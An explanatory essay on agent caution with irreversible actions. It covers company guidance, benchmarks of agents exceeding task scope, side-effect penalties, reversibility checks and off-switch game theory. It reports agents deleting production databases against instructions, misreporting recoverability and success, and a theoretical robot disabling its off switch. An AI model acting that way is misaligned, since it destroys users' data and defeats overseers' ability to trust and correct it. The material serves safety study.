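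OpenAI asks for more caution from agents. If the user's goals or values are unclear, the agent should minimise the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding. As when deciding whether to ask, the agent weighs each loss by its probability, but here it counts only irreversible losses.

When an instruction may not reflect what the user intends, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards asking for confirmation or clarification before doing anything that could have bad consequences. The instruction may seem at odds with the user's goal, or the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out the word "not". The user may also have pasted in text from a web page without noticing that it contains instructions.

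### Choosing steps the agent can undo

OpenAI's list of side effects includes spending money, sending emails, deleting files, putting private data into a web request, and even generating text, which uses the user's time and money. The assistant should do no more than the task requires and prefer the steps that least disrupt the user and other people.

The agent should also prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones it can reverse itself. Suppose it could move the laptop copies either to an external drive, from which it can restore them, or to an online archive that only the user can open. The user could recover the files either way, but with the online archive they would have to correct the agent's mistake themselves.

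If a step can't be undone, OpenAI suggests backing up the current state first, doing a successful dry run, and recording what the agent did and how to reverse or mitigate it. A dry run that lists the files a command would delete can expose a mistyped folder name, but the agent still won't know whether the user wants those files gone. A backup also protects against a wrong guess about what the user wants, as long as the same action can't destroy the backup.

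If the agent is still unsure, it should make reasonable assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved. This can rule out acting on the most likely interpretation. Suppose moving the laptop copies to an external drive is worth 6 if they are the right set, because it frees the space but leaves the user with an archive, and −2 if they aren't, because the agent has to move them back. At 80% confidence, moving them is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −32 for deleting them without telling the user. Moving the copies is acceptable under either interpretation, unlike deleting them.

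### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements up to mid-November, lists no later revision. The *Model Spec* now has five organising values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also revised the guidance on side effects, which Infobae reports is now clearer about authorisation and trade-offs between goals.

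The revision also makes control of side effects a user-level principle, which developers and users can explicitly override. In the 2025 version, it was a root-level principle, which neither could override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do, such as approving a wider scope for the agent's work.

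The change may still matter for precautions. If a user now says "delete them without making copies first", the agent has a clearer basis for complying. But the agent can't infer that permission from the user's apparent hurry, because only an explicit instruction can override a user-level principle.

thezvi describes guidance on ambiguity much like that of the previous version. The model should cover the different readings where possible, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user if it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully behave this way.

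### Anthropic's guidance on waiting and working

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives more attention to how much time an agent can lose by stopping for human input on a long task. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to put a question to a person or making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to take special care with destructive actions, since a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

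In the backup example, the agent could send its question and then measure both sets, check that the external drive has room, and prepare the deletion command for each, since none of this depends on the answer. It would leave the deletion until last, so an answer that arrived before then would still be useful, unlike many of the late answers in the tests by Gulati and colleagues.

Both companies want the agent to make its choices visible, prefer reversible steps, and check with someone before doing anything seriously damaging. OpenAI gives more specific instructions, such as making a backup, doing a dry run and preferring steps the agent can reverse itself. Anthropic explains when a pause is worth the delay and leaves more to the model's judgement. thezvi sees this as a general difference between the documents, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and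 virtue.

OpenAI's approach is easier to check. A developer can see in the logs whether an agent made a backup before deleting something, whereas deciding whether it paused at the right moment takes judgement. But an agent can make the backup and still delete something it had no good reason to touch.

If nobody replies, OpenAI's instruction to avoid significant unapproved risks suggests the agent should leave the destructive step undone and say so. But doing nothing isn't always the least drastic option. If the disk will fill up overnight and stop a program the user's business depends on, moving one set of backups to an external drive will probably do less harm than waiting until morning.

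### Whether agents are more careful when more is at stake

An agent that followed this guidance would act less readily when a mistake could do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested whether agents do this with UnderSpecBench, the set of 2,208 instructions used for the earlier figures on overstepping. They started with 69 kinds of task, each modelled on a documented incident, a known software vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. For example, the tasks that involve destroying data draw on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

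Each task has 32 versions, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its object, and two levels of reach. At the lower level of reach, the operation is, according to the instruction, on a contained system, such as one used for development. At the higher level, the same operation is described as being on a shared or production system, where mistakes affect other people and are hard to undo. The versions differ only in wording and use the same files and tools.

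The agents ran in isolated containers, using real tools where possible and imitations of services too large to install. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It checked the changes against lists of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone, so no language model had to judge the damage.

Across all runs, agents acted in 65.5% of those with contained operations and 64.0% of those with far-reaching ones. The next table breaks this down by harness and model. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often an agent that acted changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

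| Harness and model | Acted, contained | Acted, far-reaching | Overstepped when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 46.1% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 60.0% | 55.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 47.4% | 48.8% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of 55.8% to 67.8% as a share of all runs, but the percentages are of only the runs in which the agent acted.

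None of the agents was much more cautious with far-reaching operations than with contained ones. The largest drop in how often an agent acted was five percentage points, for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode. In its own harness, the same model acted slightly more often on far-reaching operations. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. When agents did act, their actions were about equally likely to be safe, at 42.4% for contained operations and 43.0% for far-reaching ones.

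Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question slightly more often on far-reaching operations (47.1% of runs) than on contained ones (42.0%). Ji and colleagues describe the rate as flat, though the difference is in the right direction.

Vague instructions had a larger effect. Agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the instruction stated the action fully and in 58.5% when the action was least clear. For the object, the rate fell similarly, from 70.9% to 59.5%. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can turn a missing object into a definite question, such as which branch the user means, but a warning that the operation affects production doesn't point to any missing fact.

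That explains why the agents didn't ask more questions, but not why they acted just as often. An agent with nothing to ask can still hold back, and in Horvitz's scheme it needs more confidence before acting when the possible loss is larger.

The results are good evidence that these agents did not adjust to the stakes, but the test has limits. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two levels of reach give a weaker contrast than four levels of clarity. Because the surroundings were identical, an agent that inspected them may also have found little to confirm that it was working on a production system. The models were not the strongest available, so the results leave open whether stronger models adjust to the stakes. The OpenAI model tested was a small one, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, in July 2026, the month the study appeared.

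### Doing more than the task required

An agent can find the right object and still take too drastic a step, such as forcing the deletion of a protected branch. UnderSpecBench counts this as exceeding the scope of the task, along with changes that spread to other people's things. Among runs in which the agent acted, few affected a wrong target when the instruction named its object uniquely, but 31.4% still exceeded the scope. With the vaguest references, 87.0% exceeded it. Naming the object clearly helps a great deal, but the agent may still carry out the instruction too drastically.

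How often agents exceeded the scope also depended heavily on the kind of system. In seven of the nine areas of work tested, such as managing code or clearing out old builds, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. The share was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In these two areas, services share settings such as routing rules, alerts and quotas, so a change meant for one service can affect others. An agent may sincerely report that it changed one line in one file without having checked what else depends on that line. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in this kind of work, though they caution that the infrastructure figure is based on only a few tasks.

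Tests that count only completed tasks would hide much of this. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, so it had the highest rate of safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, but also overstepped most often.

UnderSpecBench can't measure how often agents choose a milder substitute, because each task has a single correct outcome. Ji and colleagues note that an agent may get no credit for a defensible alternative. An agent that archived a file instead of deleting it could fail the test despite following OpenAI's advice. Such cases probably account for few of the violations, since many involved objects the user never meant the agent to touch.

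### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said that it should never have been possible. Lemkin wrote that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, and that it wrongly told him the data couldn't be recovered. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this isn't evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

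If Lemkin's account is right, the Replit case is a poor example of underspecification, since the agent had a clear instruction and broke it. Neither a stated assumption nor a clarifying question would have helped. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which protects the data whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

The loss of PocketOS's production database and backups in 2026 is closer to the problem of unclear limits. Ji and colleagues attribute it to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to its reported task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Another interpretation is that the agent may have needed better judgement or narrower access more than a better instruction, because an instruction to work on staging already implies that production is off limits.

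The loss of the backups matters under either interpretation. They were backups of the whole storage volume, and the agent was able to delete them along with the database. An agent that had checked for a backup before acting would have found one and might have concluded that the deletion was reversible. Before relying on a backup, an agent needs to know that its next action can't destroy the backup too.

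## Comparing options by how reversible they are

An agent meant to take the least drastic option needs a way to rank its options. One natural test is how easily someone could undo each one. In the 1970s, economists explained why and when being able to undo a choice has value.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will benefit from keeping it. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If the decision-maker expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value, known as quasi-option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached much the same result.

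Suppose an agent is 97% sure that "remove the old backups" means the laptop copies, and the user is away until Friday. With the earlier values, deleting those copies now is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7, which is better than leaving both sets in place for good, which is worth 0. But on Friday the user can tell the agent which set to delete. If the delay reduces the value by 3, waiting is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent should wait. If it expected to learn nothing by Friday, waiting would be worth only 3.7 − 3 = 0.7, so the chance to learn adds 6.3.

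According to the OECD, this extra value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) write in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The user's return on Friday fits that assumption. But if the user never reads messages and would notice a missing folder, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and more by moving the folder somewhere safe.

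### Archiving the backups

Suppose the agent can also move the laptop copies to an online archive that only the user can open. As with the external drive, this is worth 6 if they are the right set, but −3 if they aren't, because the user has to retrieve them. The table compares the options when the agent is 80% sure the user means the laptop copies.

| Option | User means the laptop copies | User means the snapshots | Expected value |
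|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the laptop copies | 10 | −200 | −32 |
| Archive the laptop copies | 6 | −3 | 4.2 |
| Leave both sets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, at a cost of 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Archiving is far better than deleting, but worse than asking unless the penalty for asking is more than 5.8. If the agent can't ask, it should leave both sets alone when it is less than one-third sure, archive the laptop copies when it is between one-third and 98% sure, and delete them only when it is more than 98% sure. Without the option to archive, it would delete them once it was about 95% sure, so a reversible option raises the confidence the agent needs before it does something permanent.

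These figures treat archiving as final. If the user replies on Friday, they can delete the archived copies or retrieve them, so archiving is worth more than 4.2. A reply adds nothing to the value of deletion, because it comes too late.

### Relative reachability

In this example a person supplied the values. An agent with many kinds of task would have to avoid damage without a list of everything the user cares about. Researchers have worked on this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

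total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and β sets the weight on d. A simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But then any irreversible step incurs the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the probability that the agent could ever get from state x to state y. If s′ is the baseline state, sₜ is the current state and there are |S| states in all, then

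d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where the sum runs over every state s. The researchers also use a version that gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

The backups have four possible states: both sets exist, only the laptop copies exist, only the snapshots exist, or neither exists. The agent can reach all four at the start. Deleting the laptop copies puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and deleting both sets puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Moving the laptop copies to an external drive from which the agent can restore them incurs no penalty. But because the formula counts what the agent can reach, moving them to a drive that only the user can open could incur the same penalty as deleting them, unless the designer includes the user's actions in the model.

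Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path that let it move the box back. With the simpler penalty, it pushed the box into the corner.

These are early results in very small environments. The method compares every pair of states, which is impossible for an agent working on a real computer. The researchers also chose the best of eight values of β for each environment using a score hidden from the agent, and someone deploying an agent would not have that score.

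### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same figure if it did nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

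R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The table applies this to the backups with three auxiliary goals and invented scores.

| Other goal | Do nothing | Move copies to external drive | Delete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a file from the old laptop | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Restore an earlier version of a document | 10 | 10 | 10 |
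| Install a large program | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty before multiplying by λ | 0 | 7/24 = 0.29 | 16/24 = 0.67 |

Deletion has the larger penalty because it makes one goal impossible. But both actions also incur a penalty for freeing disk space, which the user wanted. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, which would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hold back changes people want.

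The experiments used random auxiliary goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent can preserve its ability to do what people really want without knowing what that is. The experiments were again run in a handful of gridworlds, and the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

### Planning for what the designer may have meant

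A user who writes "remove the old backups" may think the disk holds only one old set. Their instruction is then good evidence of what they want done with that set, but weak evidence of what they want done with a second set they had forgotten. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions, the formulas used to score each outcome for an agent.

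They assume that a designer chooses a reward that works well in the environment the designer has in mind. If w̃ is the stated reward, M̃ is that environment and w is a reward the designer might really have wanted, then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the initial probability of w, and φ̃ describes what the agent would typically encounter in M̃ if it pursued the stated reward. w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β is how well the designer chooses, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have done.

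Suppose the designer pictured only dirt and grass, and the robot now finds lava. The lava entry in φ̃ is zero, so the stated reward carries no information about whether lava is harmless or deadly. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards wᵢ and chooses the route ξ that does best under the least favourable of them, where φ(ξ) describes what it meets on that route:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

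In the experiments, the training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that took the stated reward literally often drove into it, while those using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier trained on familiar terrain first labelled each square, because the stated reward then depended on the labels, which aren't a linear function of the sensor readings. This made it harder to infer what the designer might have wanted.

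This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method also can't correct a reward that was already wrong for the familiar environment. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the designer chose a good reward for the familiar environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to progress.

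### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved, given what the user wanted. For an action a and a possible goal g,

regret(a, g) = value of the best action for g − value of a for g

The minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the rule to uncertain rewards and traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

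In the backups example, the best action for either goal is to delete the right set, which is worth 10. The largest possible regret is 210 for deleting the laptop copies, 13 for archiving them, 10 for leaving both sets alone and 2 for asking. Under minimax regret, the agent should therefore ask, and if it can't, it should leave both sets alone. But archiving has a higher expected value than leaving both sets alone, 4.2 against 0. The two rules disagree because minimax regret doesn't take into account the agent's 80% confidence that the user means the laptop copies.

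That is an advantage when the agent's probabilities are unreliable, since the rule limits how much better any other choice could turn out. But ignoring good evidence is wasteful, and the result depends on which goals the agent considers possible. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a small regret for one set of options doesn't mean the agent has learned the person's preferences. An agent that finds a safe way to handle the backups may be just as uncertain about what the user wants when next asked to tidy the disk.

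### Reversibility checks for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents mostly use simpler checks on individual tool calls. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) stay closer to the formal work by penalising actions that several automated reviewers score very differently from a cautious default.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for those such as sending content to outsiders. For a call to count as exactly reversible, it must meet three conditions:

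- there is a full record of the previous state;
- the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

By default, their system asks for approval from R2 upwards and puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4.

People can disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 tools and gave 75 the same class as the project's draft list, 67 a higher one and six a lower one. Many of the differences concerned whether outsiders might have seen a change, or who could reverse it. Sufi is a co-author and an AI system proposed most of the ratings, so the review does not measure accuracy or independent agreement.

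In *POLAR* (2026), the software searches for a way to reverse a call before approving it. An exact inverse gets full weight, a repair that loses something gets less, and an effect outside the system gets zero. *CoAgent* (2026) makes each tool save what a reversal would need before the tool acts because, for example, a deleted database can no longer be copied.

When an agent doesn't know whether a tool call can be reversed, assuming it can't is safer, though it interrupts people more often. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that, when it can't find a way to reverse a tool's effects, assumes there were none. This avoids needless repairs, but the system could treat a task as fully reversed even though the agent had sent an email.

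A model's own assessment of what it can undo is a poor substitute for these checks. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Jason Lemkin could recover his database. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a company spokesperson said that saved checkpoints did restore it, and that Replit has since made its agent search the documentation before answering such questions.

Some agents act more readily when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents with a reversible action, and in one condition four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. That would be reasonable if they also told the user, who can't ask for a reversal without knowing that something happened. But in another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

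### What to compare an action with

Both reinforcement-learning penalties measure change from a baseline, and a poor baseline can make a cautious agent meddle. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because it could not restore that state once the customer had eaten the dish.

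Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

The stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. It avoided both problems, provided the agent also looked ahead to delayed effects. Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five gridworlds, and the table shows which behaved as intended.

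| Design | Kept crate out of corner | Avoided bumping into person | Left off-switch alone | Didn't put vase back | Didn't block moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
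| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it penalised gains and used the stepwise baseline. The baseline therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between counting states and counting goals.

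The same difficulty arises when people undo an agent's work on real files. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a later edit by someone else. Restoring the saved copy of the original erased the later edit too. In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row added afterwards, although the database then looked as it had at the start. Merging the versions preserved later edits in separate paragraphs, and when edits overlapped, the procedure stopped instead of overwriting them.

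### When doing nothing is the drastic option

The stepwise baseline still assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. They suggest following the road as the baseline, but acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to define in general. It is probably easier to define for an agent with a narrow job, because its developer can specify a fallback routine, such as continuing to pay the usual bills.

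Waiting can also be irreversible. If a fare expires at midnight, an agent that waits until morning for an answer has made the choice for the user. Buying a non-refundable ticket would also commit the user, but a refundable ticket or a temporary hold, if the airline offers one, would keep the choice open. Similarly, installing a security update is often easier to undo than leaving a fault unpatched, because an administrator can often remove a faulty update but can't take back data that an intruder has copied.

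The calculations can handle such cases as long as they don't automatically set the value of inaction to zero. In the earlier case of a disk that fills up overnight, suppose the loss would be 20. Leaving both sets of backups alone is then worth −20, and its largest regret rises from 10 to 30. Archiving the laptop copies still has a largest regret of 13 and an expected value of 4.2, so it is now the better choice under both rules.

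### Messages, payments and disclosed data

An agent can delete a message from a shared channel, but people who have read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep deliberate disclosure in their highest class even when the sender can delete the message or a backup exists. Payments pose a similar problem. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, left checkpoint restoration out of its main comparison partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

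An agent has to guard against mistakes before it takes an irreversible action. It can save an email as a draft, or prepare a payment and leave the user to release it. *CoAgent* delays irreversible calls until other agents whose work takes precedence have finished, so that a conflict with them won't require undoing the call. This delay doesn't help if the agent has the wrong recipient. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that sends a message without knowing which email address the user intended. A checker that tests only whether the goal was met may still mark the task complete.

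Once an agent has sent a message, it can only limit any damage, for example by telling the user promptly. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats limiting damage as a choice among imperfect repairs, which people judge partly by whether they cause further harm.

### Small steps that add up

A series of steps can be irreversible even when someone could undo each one at the time. If two sets of backups contain the same photographs, an agent can delete either set without losing them, but not both. A later step can also destroy the means of reversing an earlier one. In a test from *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive a file and then delete everything in the folder. It deleted the new archive along with the rest and reported success.

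A harness can guard against this by recording what each reversal depends on and treating any step that would destroy it as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi do something similar for disclosure. Neither reading a private file nor opening a web page changes anything, but an agent that does both could leak the file's contents in the web request. So once an agent has read data, their guard requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

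They applied this guard to recordings of an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these, they could identify the action that carried out an attacker's planted instruction. The guard would have asked before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule that asked before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But these replays don't show what users would have answered or whether the attacks would have failed.

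Over a long task, a small risk of irreversible damage at each step can add up to a large one. If each step has a probability ε of causing such damage, the probability that it happens at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, that probability is 63% over 1,000 steps. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses this reasoning to show that returning an agent to its starting state at regular intervals limits the risk within each interval. A reset restores only what the harness controls, so an agent with access to email and bank accounts needs a separate check on steps that affect anything outside the harness.

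## Deferring to the principal and seeking permission

An agent can defer to its principal by leaving the last step to them, for example by saving an email as a draft or preparing a payment without releasing it. Deferring takes up the principal's time, but a simple model from game theory shows why even a confident agent should often do it, and when it should not.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot moves first and can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it wants to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. For an agent working on someone's files, waiting is like showing an approval prompt, and being switched off is like the user answering no.

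Let U be the value of the action to the human, which may be negative. Not acting is worth 0. The robot wants the best outcome for the human but doesn't know U, so it assigns a probability to each possible value. In the simplest version, the human knows U and allows the action unless it would do harm. The game is played only once, and the human's answer is the robot's only way of learning more about U.

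Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and stopping is worth 0. A principal who never makes mistakes approves the action only if it is worth 10, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

In general, deferring to a faultless human beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

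The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by stopping, which is 7 in the example. The second is the harm it would risk by acting, which is 6. Deferring therefore gains 6 over acting, the next best option. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring to a faultless human, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. As with asking a question, deferring helps because the human's answer can change what the robot does.

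The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but it does not disappear. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's answer as evidence. If it regarded refusals as random events, like power cuts, and expected them half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and it would do better to act at once. Even a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly may have reason to defer, because the human may know a fact that it doesn't. For example, an agent may know that the user wants to keep any photograph with no second copy, but not know that a folder contains such photographs.

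### A principal who makes mistakes

Real principals sometimes approve things they shouldn't. If the principal in the example approves every good action and 90% of bad ones, deferring is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.6. That is only 0.6 better than acting without asking, so the agent should act without asking if the burden of a prompt on the principal exceeds 0.6. With a faultless principal, that threshold would be 6.

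Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a less troublesome kind of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human approves an action is

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. The second row of the table uses this formula with β = 10. The others use invented rates.

| Principal | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | Value of deferring |
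|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 100% | 0% | 7.0 |
| Errs less when more is at stake | 73% | 12% | 4.4 |
| Approves nearly everything | 100% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Approves 90% of everything | 90% | 90% | 0.9 |

The principal in the second row wrongly refuses more than a quarter of good actions, but deferring to them is still much better than acting. In the last row, the principal's answers are unrelated to whether the action is good, and the agent would serve the principal slightly better by not asking.

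How much the agent gains also depends on how unsure it is. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² × E[s(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here s(U) is how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's answers depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

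Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly. Both facts reduce the benefit of deferring, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates preferences from what a human communicates. If the human is fallible, the robot must be uncertain to have any chance of leaving its off switch alone.

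A designer could try to make an agent more deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain becomes too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that this approach would work poorly for an agent with many tools.

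### When following orders does worse

In the off-switch game, the human's refusal is final if the robot has chosen to wait. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that can override orders. At each step, a human orders an action, and the robot either takes it or chooses another. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. A blindly obedient robot follows every order, while the alternative robot treats orders as evidence of her preferences and takes the action that best satisfies its estimate of them. Software that corrects a programmer's obvious typing error works this way.

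If the second robot has an accurate model of the human and makes the best use of its evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the human ever makes mistakes. Its advantage comes entirely from disobeying, since both robots do the same thing when it follows an order. A human who makes more mistakes stands to gain more from the second robot in the long run, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

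The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations where the robot considered too few features of each action, it disobeyed more than it should have, and the human could have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model and still outperformed one that always obeyed.

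Suppose an agent judges backups only by their age and size, and the user orders it to delete the small, recent set and keep the large, old one. No preference for newer or smaller files can explain that order, so the agent concludes that the user made a mistake, but the old set contains records she needs for a court case. The agent most needs to obey in cases like this, where its failure to make sense of the order is a sign that its model lacks something.

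Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing features, so the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

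The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for agents that infer a user's preferences from a short request and a few files, since they are likely to miss something. The model also leaves out an agent's usual option of telling the user that an order looks mistaken and asking about it before carrying it out.

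### Fully updated deference

The gain from deferring depends on the principal knowing something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might have reason to disable the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In the worked example, an agent that could find out with certainty whether the action was good would get 7 without asking. If the principal approved 90% of bad actions, asking would be worth only 1.6.

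Arbital, a former online reference work that covered AI alignment, develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. In its example, an AI thinks that one of three sets of preferences is correct and that people know which. The AI starts acting on the first set, then sees people moving to shut it down. It takes this as evidence against the first set and now gives each of the other two a 50% probability. It may accept the shutdown, because people will go on to pursue the correct set, while its own compromise between the two might do badly by both.

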